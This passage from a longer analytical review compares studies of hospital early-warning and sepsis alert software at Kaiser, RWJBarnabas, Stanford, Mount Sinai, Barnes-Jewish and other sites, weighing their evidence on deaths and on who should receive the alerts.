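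The staggered launch makes this comparison stronger than a simple before-and-after one. If every Kaiser hospital had adopted a better antibiotic policy in January 2018, the benefit would look like an effect of the programme in a before-and-after study. But only seven of the 19 hospitals had the programme by then, so an improvement at all 19 would show up as an effect of the date instead. The method can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes that arrived at each hospital with it. Kaiser made such changes, giving hospitals in the programme round-the-clock rapid response nurses with no patients of their own and standardising palliative care.

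Kaiser randomised the launch order only among the three hospitals where it expected the most deaths and other outcomes, and those three went first. It chose the order of the other 16 for practical and geographic reasons. Because the early hospitals had longer to collect cases, the first six supplied about three-quarters of the patients in the programme group. The death rate fell at all 19 hospitals, but at one it fell only from 25% to 24%, and the last two to launch had fewer than 100 programme patients each.

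At Kaiser, deaths in hospital fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 14.4% to 9.8%. Deaths within 30 days of the alert, wherever they happened, also fell, which would not have happened if the programme had only changed where patients died. If response teams have more conversations about palliative care, more patients may go home or to a hospice to die, and this lowers the hospital's own death rate even if nobody lives longer.

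It is less clear how the programme could have saved these patients. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their instructions about resuscitation. They found that fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care, which benefits patients and families but would not lower the death rate. The researchers could not establish exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, so they may have missed cases where staff gave the same treatments sooner.

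The paper does not rule out the other possibility, a broad change in the hospitals' culture. Such a change should also have helped patients who never triggered an alert. Their adjusted risk of death within 30 days of admission was 0.97 times what it had been (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so they gained little or nothing. This is evidence against the cultural explanation, though not decisive, because better habits might matter most for the sickest patients. Intensive care admissions fell by 6% among patients without alerts, which the programme does not obviously explain.

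### RWJBarnabas before and after

Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the RWJBarnabas results in NEJM AI in July 2026. The results covered 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals who were classed as high-risk because their Epic Deterioration Index reached the red zone, at around 60. RWJBarnabas Health reports that 23.1% of such patients died in hospital before the alerts began and 18.6% afterwards, and that the odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for risk. Transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

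Before adjustment, the odds of death (the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive) fell from 0.30 to 0.23, or by 24%. The adjusted reduction was 18%, so some of the raw improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. An 18% cut in the odds lowers the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%. That is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 fewer in the raw figures. It is also a 14% lower risk of death, close to Kaiser's 16%.

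Adjusting for recorded differences in age or illness can't separate the programme's effect from that of other improvements at the same hospitals, and RWJBarnabas was making several. In June 2024, Cheney reported that the system had introduced a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders and had begun reviewing deaths and sharing the lessons between hospitals. It was also working on intensive care staffing, bed numbers and the treatment of patients on ventilators. Its chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, said that deaths across the system had fallen by 20% in two years.

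Most of that fall can't have come from the texts to response teams, because most of the hospitals began sending them only in March 2024, near the end of the two years. In August 2024, Becker's reported in *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* that inpatient deaths had fallen 15% six months into the system-wide rollout, which the health system equated to about 100 lives saved. Some of those lives may also be counted in the 20% fall that Anderson had attributed to the whole set of initiatives two months earlier.

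RWJBarnabas began this work as it came out of the coronavirus pandemic, after its leaders learned from an analysis that deaths could be lower. Organisations tend to start improvement programmes when their results are poor, and unusually poor results often improve somewhat without any programme. If the baseline period included waves of Covid-19, almost any later period would look better.

Better record-keeping could also lower the death rate in the red group without saving anyone. The software scores only what staff enter. If nurses who have learned about the index record vital signs more often, more patients will reach the red threshold, including some with one bad reading who were never in much danger. Adding them lowers the group's average risk. RWJBarnabas was also still moving to Epic's record system, with the last stage due in October 2024. To check for this problem, Kaiser compared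 how often staff took vital signs and found no important difference, which makes its result more convincing.

### Whether the extra calls could explain the fall

The texts could save lives most directly by bringing a response team to patients who would not otherwise have had one. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, or 12.2 more per 100 stays. For these extra calls alone to account for 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays, about one in four would have to save a life. To account for the unadjusted figure of 4.5, more than one in three would have to.

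That rate is implausibly high. If the 12.2 additional patients had the group's average risk of 23.1%, 2.8 of them would have died without a call, so even saving all of them would not explain the change. The additional patients may have been sicker than average, but the table shows that this makes the rate only slightly more plausible.

| Risk of death without a call | Share of those deaths the team prevents | Deaths prevented per 100 high-risk stays |
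|---|---|---|
| 23.1% | One quarter | 0.7 |
| 23.1% | All | 2.8 |
| 50% | One quarter | 1.5 |
| 50% | One half | 3.1 |

Even the figure in the last row is below 3.3, and it assumes that half of the additional patients would have died without the team and that the team saved half of those. Kaiser's entire programme prevented about one in six deaths among the patients it flagged. At that rate, the additional calls at RWJBarnabas would have prevented about 0.5 deaths per 100 stays if the patients were at average risk, or about 1 per 100 if half of them would have died without the team.

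The count of 12.2 is a net figure, so it could understate how many new patients the team reached. For example, the texts might have led to calls for 20 new patients while ward nurses stopped calling about eight others. Visits not recorded as calls would also add to the number reached, but it would take many to close the gap.

Earlier visits are a more likely source of some of the benefit. About 25 patients in every 100 would have had a call anyway, and a text could have brought the team to them sooner. If 40% of those patients (about ten) would have died, and earlier treatment saved one in ten of them, there would be one fewer death per 100 stays. The effect depends on how much sooner the team came, and a text sent only at a score of 60 may arrive only shortly before a nurse would have called.

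Under these assumptions, the new calls and the earlier ones together prevent perhaps one and a half or two of the 3.3 deaths, so something else must account for the rest. Staff education could have changed the care of the 62 or so patients in every 100 who never had a call, for instance if their own nurses checked them more often after seeing a high score in the record. RWJBarnabas's researchers credit a combination of education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and texts to the response team. Improvements in sepsis treatment and intensive care, unrelated to who received the texts, could also have prevented some of the deaths.

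An older British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), compared two ward areas of a general hospital before and after an electronic system began relaying abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and deaths fell from 173 to 147. This works out at about 4.2 more notifications and 1.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients, or one fewer death for every two or three additional notifications, which is almost the same puzzling ratio as in RWJBarnabas's raw figures. It could mean that automatic notification also makes existing calls faster, or that before-and-after studies of this kind pick up other improvements. The number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135, but this doesn't explain the fall in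 deaths, because more such orders would normally go with more deaths.

Pennic, writing in the trade press, took the steady rate of intensive care transfers at RWJBarnabas as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers. Early treatment on the ward may well have done so, but the rate could also have held steady because the team sent some patients to intensive care sooner and agreed with others, or their families, on comfort care instead. RWJBarnabas measured only deaths in hospital, so patients receiving comfort care who left for a hospice would count as survivors. It could avoid this problem by using a 30-day measure, as Kaiser does.

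### Patients just above and below Stanford's threshold

Stanford Hospital used the same Epic index but sent the alert to the patient's own nurse and physician, without a third person screening it. Between January and October 2021, it introduced the alert on four general medical units, at a threshold of 65. After an alert, the nurse and physician were supposed to hold a short huddle and go through a checklist of reasons the patient might get worse. They were also supposed to consider preventive steps and plan what to do if the patient deteriorated further, but the alert did not require any particular treatment.

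Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with those who just reached it. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one who peaks at 65.2, but only the second triggers an alert, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them. Close to the threshold, chance therefore largely determines who triggers an alert, much as it determines who gets treated in a randomised trial, and this balances the two groups even on characteristics that nobody recorded.

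The method is called regression discontinuity. Patients with higher scores have more emergencies, so a graph of emergencies against scores slopes upwards. The researchers fit one line to the patients below 65 and another to those above. If the alert makes no difference, the two lines should meet at 65. If the alert prevents emergencies, the second line starts lower than the first one ends, and the gap at 65 is the estimated effect.

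Gallo and colleagues applied this to the 963 patients, out of 9,938 admitted to the units, whose scores peaked within seven points of the threshold of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. Patients on the two sides had similar ages and burdens of other disease, and scores didn't bunch on one side of the threshold, as they might if someone had been manipulating them. The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,731 patients from before the launch and from other units, whose scores the software calculated but showed to no one. They found no significant gap, as expected when no alert goes out.

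These checks are good evidence that the alert and the huddle caused the difference. At Stanford, patients on both sides of the threshold were on the same units at the same time, with the same staff and training. RWJBarnabas's comparison is weaker evidence of causation because it can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that changed over the years.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small. When the researchers added patients whose scores were more than nine points from the threshold, the interval included zero. The result also applies only to patients whose scores peak near 65. Patients who reach 85 may be so obviously ill that the team needs no alert, and those who peak at 40 may gain little from a huddle.

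For deaths alone, the estimated rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the alert, and the interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. The study did not find that the alert saved lives, but it was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one Kaiser or RWJBarnabas reported.

Rapid response calls are also hard to interpret as an outcome. Stanford counted each call as a bad event that the huddle should prevent, while RWJBarnabas presented a large rise in calls as a sign of success. Each choice makes sense, because Stanford wanted the patient's own team to act before an emergency and RWJBarnabas wanted the response team to come sooner. But a nurse and physician who have just held a huddle may feel less need to call the response team, even if the patient is no better. At Stanford, calls and arrests together fell by 4.1 points and intensive care transfers by 7.5, but neither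 change alone was statistically significant. DIHI lists fewer rapid response events among the goals of Duke's newer deterioration tool, although that tool pages a nurse who may respond by calling the response team. A hospital can avoid this problem by judging such a tool on cardiac arrests and deaths instead.

### Mount Sinai's units and the sepsis alerts

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) describes a study of 2,740 adults at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The study compared four medical and surgical units with each other instead of comparing time periods. On some units, the software sent alerts to the patient's nurses and physicians or to a response team of intensive care physicians. On the others, it produced alerts but did not send them, and the response team came only when patients met the usual criteria.

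Patients whose alerts were sent were 43% more likely to have their care escalated. They were also more likely to receive drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. Both groups were in the same hospital during the same months, so long-term trends can't explain the difference, as they might in RWJBarnabas's comparison. But the study had only four units. If one of them had an especially good charge nurse, or took in healthier patients, the difference would look like an effect of the alerts. The pandemic also ended the study early.

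It is hard to say whether the rise in escalations was a good result. The lead author, Matthew Levin, said the team had wanted to see whether alerts could reduce the need for intensive care as well as deaths. The paper's title, *Machine learning alerts to prevent escalation of care*, also suggests that the team hoped for fewer escalations, and its main outcome was the rate of escalation per 1,000 patient bed days. If so, the main result was the opposite of what the team hoped for, and the case for the programme depends on the secondary finding that deaths fell. Escalations could have risen while deaths fell if the alerts led physicians to treat patients sooner. The finding about deaths comes from only four units and still needs confirmation elsewhere.

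Mount Sinai later put the algorithm on all its step-down units but changed the response. Every day, a team of intensive care physicians visits the 15 patients with the highest scores and advises the staff treating them. This guarantees that an expert sees those patients, and the physicians can plan for 15 visits, which they can't do with alerts. However, a patient whose score jumps an hour after the round may have to wait for someone to notice by other means. The study tested alerts, so its results don't directly apply to this arrangement.

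The University of Pennsylvania's health system had less success with two sepsis alerts. According to *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025), the first tool detected patients who already had signs of severe sepsis, and clinicians found it largely redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of those patients. The developers then built a second tool to predict sepsis before it began. Clinicians liked this one less, and it led to fewer changes in treatment. Patients often looked stable when the alert arrived, and the hospitals had not established what staff should do next.

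The two results show that a sepsis alert may be useful only for a short period. Emergency physicians at Duke complained that some alerts came too late, when patients were already in treatment, and others too early, when patients still looked stable. A nurse who reads the chart can filter out the late alerts. For the early ones, the hospital needs an agreed action that is reasonable at that stage, such as repeating the vital signs in an hour. Pennsylvania's developers suggested limiting alerts to groups of patients in whom clinicians tend to miss sepsis and who stand to gain most from early treatment.

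Sepsis alerts have had better results elsewhere. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from England's public funder of health research, reports on an alert used in hospitals in north-west London. Patients it flagged had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Faster antibiotics may explain the reduction in deaths, whereas Kaiser's study could not identify a mechanism. The summary credits both the alert and its fit with clinical routines, so the difference from Pennsylvania's results may be due as much to the response as to the software.

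Duke registered a planned before-and-after comparison of sepsis bundle completion (NCT03655626). Emergency staff had plenty of room to improve completion, and the nurses' calls directly targeted it. But a higher completion rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths, especially if the additional patients who received the full bundle were those with the mildest illness. Duke also retrained staff, changed the app two months after launch and later dropped some of the calls, so a comparison of the two periods would average over several versions of the nurse's job.

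### Separating the intermediary from the programme

| Programme | Comparison group | First recipient of the alert | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Patients at hospitals that did not yet have the programme | Remote monitoring nurse | 15.8% against 20.4% within 30 days |
| RWJBarnabas | High-risk patients before the programme | Rapid response team | 18.6% against 23.1% in hospital |
| Stanford | Patients just below the threshold | Patient's own nurse and physician | No clear difference |
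| Mount Sinai | Units where the software sent no alerts | Patient's nurses and physicians, or a response team | Fewer within 30 days |

The table shows about the same adjusted reduction in risk at Kaiser, where a remote nurse screened the alerts, as at RWJBarnabas, which used no screener. This suggests that deaths can fall without a screening nurse. Kaiser's screening nurses may still have made a difference, because its alerts came earlier, at a lower level of risk, and might have overwhelmed the rapid response nurses without screening.

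In all four studies, the comparison patients received no part of the programme. At Kaiser they had no alert, no remote nurse and no structured assessment by a rapid response nurse. The Kaiser result therefore can't show what would have happened if the alerts had gone directly to the rapid response nurses. Escobar and colleagues leave the separate contributions of the model, the rescue procedures and palliative care to future research. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* credits the workflow and close collaboration between staff as well as the software.

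A good response team might produce much of the benefit without predictive software. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* compared 77,021 patients before a hospital introduced its team with 79,013 afterwards. Deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges, and the risk of death was about 17% lower after adjustment for the trend over the previous three years. Kaiser's effect was roughly the same size, but it was measured only in high-risk patients. When Kaiser introduced its alerts, it also guaranteed each hospital a rapid response nurse with no other patients. If that nurse accounted for most of the benefit, a hospital that bought the software without paying for the nurse would benefit much less.

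Duke's old pop-up had no measurable effect on deaths or intensive care transfers, which is some evidence that an alert achieves little without an organised response. But the pop-up also used a much poorer score than Kaiser's software, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of who receives the alert either.

At Kaiser's two pilot hospitals, staff saw the scores themselves and there was no remote nurse, so these hospitals could in principle be compared with the other 19. Escobar and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because the procedure was different, and found similar results when they included them. This is weak evidence about how the two procedures compare, because only two of the 21 hospitals were pilots, and two would be too few for a reliable answer even if researchers analysed them separately.

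Any hospital that stores its scores could use Stanford's method with little extra work. RWJBarnabas could compare patients who peaked just below its red line with those who just crossed it. Both groups had the same trained staff, sepsis orders and number of intensive care beds, but only the second group triggered a text to the response team. A difference in deaths at the line would be much better evidence that the texts prevent deaths than the difference between years. At Kaiser, where ward staff don't see the scores, the same analysis would show the effect of the two nurses' response. It would need many patients near the threshold, which Kaiser probably has, since patients crossed it in 15,487 stays under the programme by February 2019.

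To measure the screening nurse's effect, a hospital would have to keep everything else the same, including the software, alert threshold and rapid response team. It could send all alerts straight to the team in some months and through a screening nurse in others. It would then count deaths and cardiac arrests among all patients who triggered an alert, including those the nurse screened out.

### Patients the software misses

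An alert-based programme can't help patients who never trigger an alert. At Kaiser's threshold, the software catches 49% of deteriorations. The death rates in the Escobar paper imply that about half of the ward patients who later died in hospital had never crossed the threshold. Some of these deaths were probably expected and others sudden, but this is still a large group of patients for whom the hospital depends on someone noticing that they are getting worse.

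In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) studied 4,634 rapid response calls at a large private hospital in São Paulo in 2021 and 2022. Nurses there can call the team, which is led by an intensive care physician, because they are worried, even if every vital sign is within limits. Worry was the only reason for 1,263 of the calls, abnormal vital signs were the only reason for 1,574, and 1,797 involved both.

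| Reason for the call | Calls | Transferred to intensive care | Given medication | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% | 75% | 43% |
| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 1,797 | 37% | 73% | 59% |
| Worry only | 1,263 | 40% | 77% | 55% |

Nurses' worry was evidently a good reason to call the team. When it was the only reason, 40% of the patients, or roughly 500 people, went to intensive care. Few of them would have stood out on a simple score. Six hours before the call, only 4.4% had more than five points on the Modified Early Warning Score, an older relative of NEWS, and the proportion was about as low in the other two groups. Software that also uses laboratory results and trends might have flagged more of them, but the study did not test this.

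The paper's title suggests that worry leads to better outcomes, which is less clear. Patients may have needed intensive care less often because a worried nurse called early enough for treatment on the ward to work. They may also have been less ill to begin with, since nobody had recorded an abnormal vital sign. This second explanation fits poorly with the middle row of the table, where patients did have abnormal signs but only 37% went to intensive care. But a nurse's workload or experience could affect both how they worded a call and when they made it, and Gentil and colleagues conclude that their study can't establish cause and effect.

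Gentil and colleagues cite a review of 25 early-warning systems, seven of which allowed staff concern to trigger a call. This option matters more as hospitals rely on software to raise the alarm, because a nurse may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. Kaiser's results give some reassurance, since deaths among patients without alerts did not rise after the programme began. However, Kaiser's ward staff couldn't see the scores, so a low score couldn't have influenced them. In hospitals that display the score beside the patient's name, a worried nurse could see a green label and decide not to call.

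A rapid response nurse working through a list of alerts also has less time for a colleague who phones to say that a patient doesn't look right. A figure for total calls, such as RWJBarnabas's 37.5%, would not show whether nurses were calling less as a result, because more calls from the software could hide the drop. If the hospital recorded who started each call and why, it could see whether nurses were still calling when they were worried.

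## Randomised trials of alerts sent to different staff

A randomised trial assigns alerts to patients or wards by chance, so a new sepsis protocol or a change in the mix of patients should affect both groups alike. Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a teaching hospital with 1,250 beds in St Louis, ran two such trials with essentially the same prediction software. In 2011 it sent the alerts to the ward's charge nurse, and in 2013 to the rapid response nurse.

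### Charge nurses at Barnes-Jewish

Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, studied eight general medical wards. They ranked the wards by how many alerts each would have had in earlier years, paired neighbours in the ranking, and randomly picked one ward from each pair to receive alerts. On those wards the software paged the charge nurse, who had to assess the patient and phone the responsible physician, or call the rapid response team if the patient was already deteriorating badly. The software stored the other four wards' alerts without showing them to anyone. The researchers chose charge nurses because nurses in that role seemed best placed to make a first assessment, especially in the evening, when fewer physicians were on duty.

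From late January to December 2011, 1,194 patients on the alert wards and 1,159 on the other wards crossed the threshold. On the alert wards, 16% of them went to intensive care and 10.6% died, compared with 14% and 10.1% on the other wards. The median stay was about seven days in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. The results are consistent with anything from about two fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients to three more, and a reduction in risk as large as Kaiser's, which would mean 1.6 fewer, falls within that range.

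The charge nurses received only about three alerts every two days on each ward. But Bailey and colleagues did not check whether the nurses phoned the physicians, or whether the calls changed anyone's treatment. The hospital needed a way to make sure that somebody responded if the nurses rarely phoned, but a better alert or a more useful treatment if they phoned every time and patients did no better.

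### Rapid response nurses at the same hospital

The hospital's next trial required a more definite response. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) randomised individual patients on eight medical units as soon as the software flagged them. For 286 patients the alert went to the rapid response nurse's mobile phone, and for 285 it stayed hidden. The nurse, who had no other clinical duties, had 20 minutes to respond. The team, which also included a resident and a respiratory therapist, reviewed the patient's goals of care, any missing drugs or tests, and any immediate need for oxygen, fluids or help with breathing.

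Transfers to intensive care were almost equal, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without, as were deaths, at 7.3% and 7.7%. Patients in the alert group went home sooner, after an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of seven outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance.

The alerts changed care less than might be expected from the protocol. The rapid response nurse phoned the physician for 28.7% of patients in the alert group and 19.6% in the other group, so the alerts added about nine calls per 100 patients. If one in four of those extra calls had kept a patient out of intensive care, transfers would have fallen by about two percentage points, but Kollef and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall of eight points.

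Ward nurses were also already calling the team much more often, 415 times in 2012 compared with 121 in 2009, which left fewer patients for the alerts to add. Patients in the alert group were more likely to have their oxygen levels monitored but less likely to get new antibiotics (32.2% against 42.5%). The researchers could not explain the difference in antibiotics.

Kollef and colleagues also came to doubt their main outcome, transfer to intensive care. A flagged patient may need an early, orderly transfer, so a trial that counts every transfer as a failure can misclassify a good response. They suggested deaths within 30 days as a better measure.

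### Comparing the two recipients

These trials do not show whether it matters which nurse receives the alert, because each compared alerts to one type of nurse with no alerts. The odds of death were 1.06 times as high with alerts to charge nurses as without them, and 0.95 times as high with alerts to rapid response nurses. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.89, which slightly favours rapid response nurses, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.45 to 1.76, so either recipient could be much better than the other.

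More than the recipient changed between 2011 and 2013. The hospital had made the rapid response nurse a dedicated post in 2012, and the nurse had a time limit that the charge nurses did not. Among flagged patients whose alerts stayed hidden, the death rate was 10.1% in the earlier trial and 7.7% in the later one, so the patients or their ordinary care may have differed too. The trials still give a hospital reason to doubt that a skilled nurse and a 20-minute deadline will produce a large benefit on their own.

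### Stanford's crisis nurses

Stanford got a similar result from a sepsis alert trial that began in late 2014, several years before the hospital introduced the Epic alert. The software paged a crisis nurse, an intensive care nurse who goes around the hospital helping with deteriorating patients. For medical patients it also paged the treating physician, but surgeons and some other services had opted out, so it paged only the nurse for their patients. The nurse and physician had to meet at the bedside and decide whether the patient had severe sepsis. If the physician was unavailable, the nurse could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test, so Stanford's nurses had more authority than Duke's.

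The hospital randomised 1,123 patients, 595 to live alerts and 528 to silent ones. Within three hours of the alert, 35.0% of the first group and 36.7% of the second had a new antibiotic order. In the first group 6.2% died, compared with 6.8% in the second. The hospital's quality committee stopped the trial before it reached its planned 3,000 patients because it wanted to give everyone the alert. Even so, the antibiotic figures make it unlikely that the alerts produced the four-point increase the researchers had hoped for.

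False alarms were a smaller problem than at Duke, because about 61% of the alerts were correct. But about two-thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert came, so the nurse often told physicians nothing new. Physicians also disagreed with part of the recommended treatment. In a survey covering 26 confirmed cases of severe sepsis, only two physicians had given the full recommended volume of intravenous fluid, and the most common reason for giving less was fear of overloading the patient. A nurse who makes sure a physician has seen the alert still can't settle a disagreement about how much fluid is safe.

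### A score shown to everyone treating the patient

The largest reported reduction in deaths comes from a trial of the CONCERN score, which staff saw directly, without an intermediary. The score was developed mainly at Columbia University and Mass General Brigham and is based on how nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra vital signs, add comments, write more notes, and give or withhold certain medicines. The software looks for these patterns, including their time of day, and updates the patient's risk every hour. Nurses, physicians and other prescribers see the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list when they log in, and can click it to see the reasons for the score.

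Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 ordinary wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Half the units displayed the score. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help, and staff did not have to respond to a red icon. The final results, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, cover 60,893 hospital stays between October 2020 and October 2022.

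Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the score and 265 of 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower with the score (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). The average stay was 6.6 days with the score and 7.2 without it. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff moving patients early enough to save them.

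NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. This comparison probably overstates the score's benefit because, by chance, the units without it included 12 intensive care units and the units with it only nine, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The hazard ratio is more reliable because it accounts for time in intensive care.

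The researchers counted a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Units with the score had more unplanned transfers but less sepsis, so this rule could have favoured either group. A count of all hospital deaths would be easier to interpret.

If the benefit is real, a hospital can reduce deaths without paying anyone to screen alerts. But CONCERN may replace part of what an intermediary does. A nurse who is worried about a patient normally has to get a physician's attention, and the icon lets the physician see that worry without a phone call. A hospital that shows its staff a score based on vital signs can't count on the same effect.

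Physicians can also act on warnings sent directly to them. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and warned the physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome.

### Requiring the nurse and physician to respond

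The SCREEN trial, in five Saudi hospitals, required specific staff to respond to each alert (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*). The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. The bedside nurse had to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The physician had to assess the patient and record whether the condition was consistent with sepsis. The charge nurse got a notification on a mobile device, and managers could see how quickly each ward responded.

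In SCREEN, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, the hospitals introduced the alerts on five wards at a time, in random order, until all 45 were due to have them. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts in the comparison group and eventually switches. Hospitals like the design because no ward misses out, but patients with alerts are, on average, treated at later dates than patients without them, which in SCREEN meant later in the pandemic.

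The results appeared in JAMA in March 2025. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, 3.2% of 29,442 patients with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 without them. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Both results can be right if the later patients were sicker, and 11.8% of the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the other group. The estimated benefit would then depend entirely on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

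Nurses acknowledged 73.4% of the alerts on active wards and physicians 72.3%, although a response was compulsory. Flagged patients on these wards were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% against 6.8%). However, new kidney dialysis, *C. difficile* (a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were all more common after adjustment. The alerts may have led to some unnecessary treatment, although the pandemic makes these findings uncertain too.

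| Trial | Who received the alert | Randomised | Patients or stays | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes-Jewish, 2011 | Charge nurse | 8 wards | 2,353 flagged | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Barnes-Jewish, 2013 | Rapid response nurse | Patients | 571 flagged | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Stanford | Crisis nurse, plus the physician for medical patients | Patients | 1,123 flagged | 6.2% | 6.8% |
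| CONCERN | Everyone treating the patient | 74 units | 60,893 | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| SCREEN | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and physician | 45 wards, in stages | 60,055 | 3.2% | 3.1% |

The death rates are unadjusted. Those for CONCERN and SCREEN are much lower partly because they include patients who never had a high score.

### Staff and patients who cross between groups

Randomising individual patients gives the most evenly matched groups, but the same staff then treat both groups. A physician who gets a sepsis page about one patient may look harder for sepsis in the next, whose alert is hidden. This contamination makes the comparison group more like the alert group. Duke had a similar concern when it decided against a randomised trial. In their protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021)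 explain that they randomised whole units because clinicians move around the hospital.

Contamination can hide a real benefit. Suppose an alert lowers the death rate from 10% to 8%, but comparison patients get a quarter of the benefit because their nurses have become more watchful. Their death rate falls to 9.5%, and the measured difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. The trial then needs almost 1.8 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference.

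Randomising wards reduces this problem, but patients on the same ward share nurses, physicians and habits, so each additional patient adds less information than a patient from another ward would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. The 2011 trial at Barnes-Jewish had about 294 flagged patients per ward. If *r* were only 0.01, the divisor would be 3.9, and the 2,353 patients would provide about as much information as 600 randomised individually. Bailey and colleagues used tests that treat every patient as independent, so their results are less certain than they appear.

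Patients also move between wards. In the CONCERN trial, a patient could spend three days on a unit with the score, transfer to one without it and die there the next day. The researchers would count this as a death without the score, because they assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The SCREEN researchers assigned patients to the first ward they entered, even if they moved later. Staff acknowledged about 12% of alerts in the comparison group, which should have been hidden from them, probably because some patients had moved to wards where staff could see the alerts.

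Using an intermediary makes contamination harder to avoid, because intermediaries work across wards. At Barnes-Jewish, one rapid response team served both groups in 2013. A nurse who visits a flagged patient may notice another patient in the next bed, or teach a ward nurse something that helps patients in both groups. Contamination usually shrinks a difference, so it could help explain why the trials at Barnes-Jewish and Stanford found so little difference. It is less likely to explain the large difference in the CONCERN trial.

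### A trial that would isolate the intermediary

None of these trials sent the same alerts to an intermediary for some patients and directly to the treating team for others. Evidence on whether alerts work at all is still limited. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed 22 studies from the setting where Duke launched Sepsis Watch, and only one was a randomised trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for another stepped-wedge trial of cardiac arrest predictions, in Korean hospitals.

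A hospital system could isolate the effect of an intermediary by having each ward spend six months with alerts going to an intermediary and six months with the same alerts going to the bedside nurse and physician. Because each ward would try both arrangements, a ward with unusually good nurses would not skew the comparison. A randomly chosen half of the wards would start with the intermediary, so seasonal illness would affect both arrangements about equally. The researchers could exclude the first few weeks after the switch, while staff were still following old habits.

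A remote nurse would suit this trial better than one who walks the wards, because the remote nurse would have no reason to visit wards that weren't assigned an intermediary. But an intermediary also adds nursing hours, so if patients did better, the extra hours alone might explain it. The hospital could test this by giving the direct-alert wards the same extra nursing time without asking anyone to screen alerts.

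The researchers would count deaths within 30 days. They would have to keep every flagged patient in the assigned group, whether or not anyone responded to the alert. The Korean study *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* instead grouped patients by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, so its groups may have differed before anyone acted.

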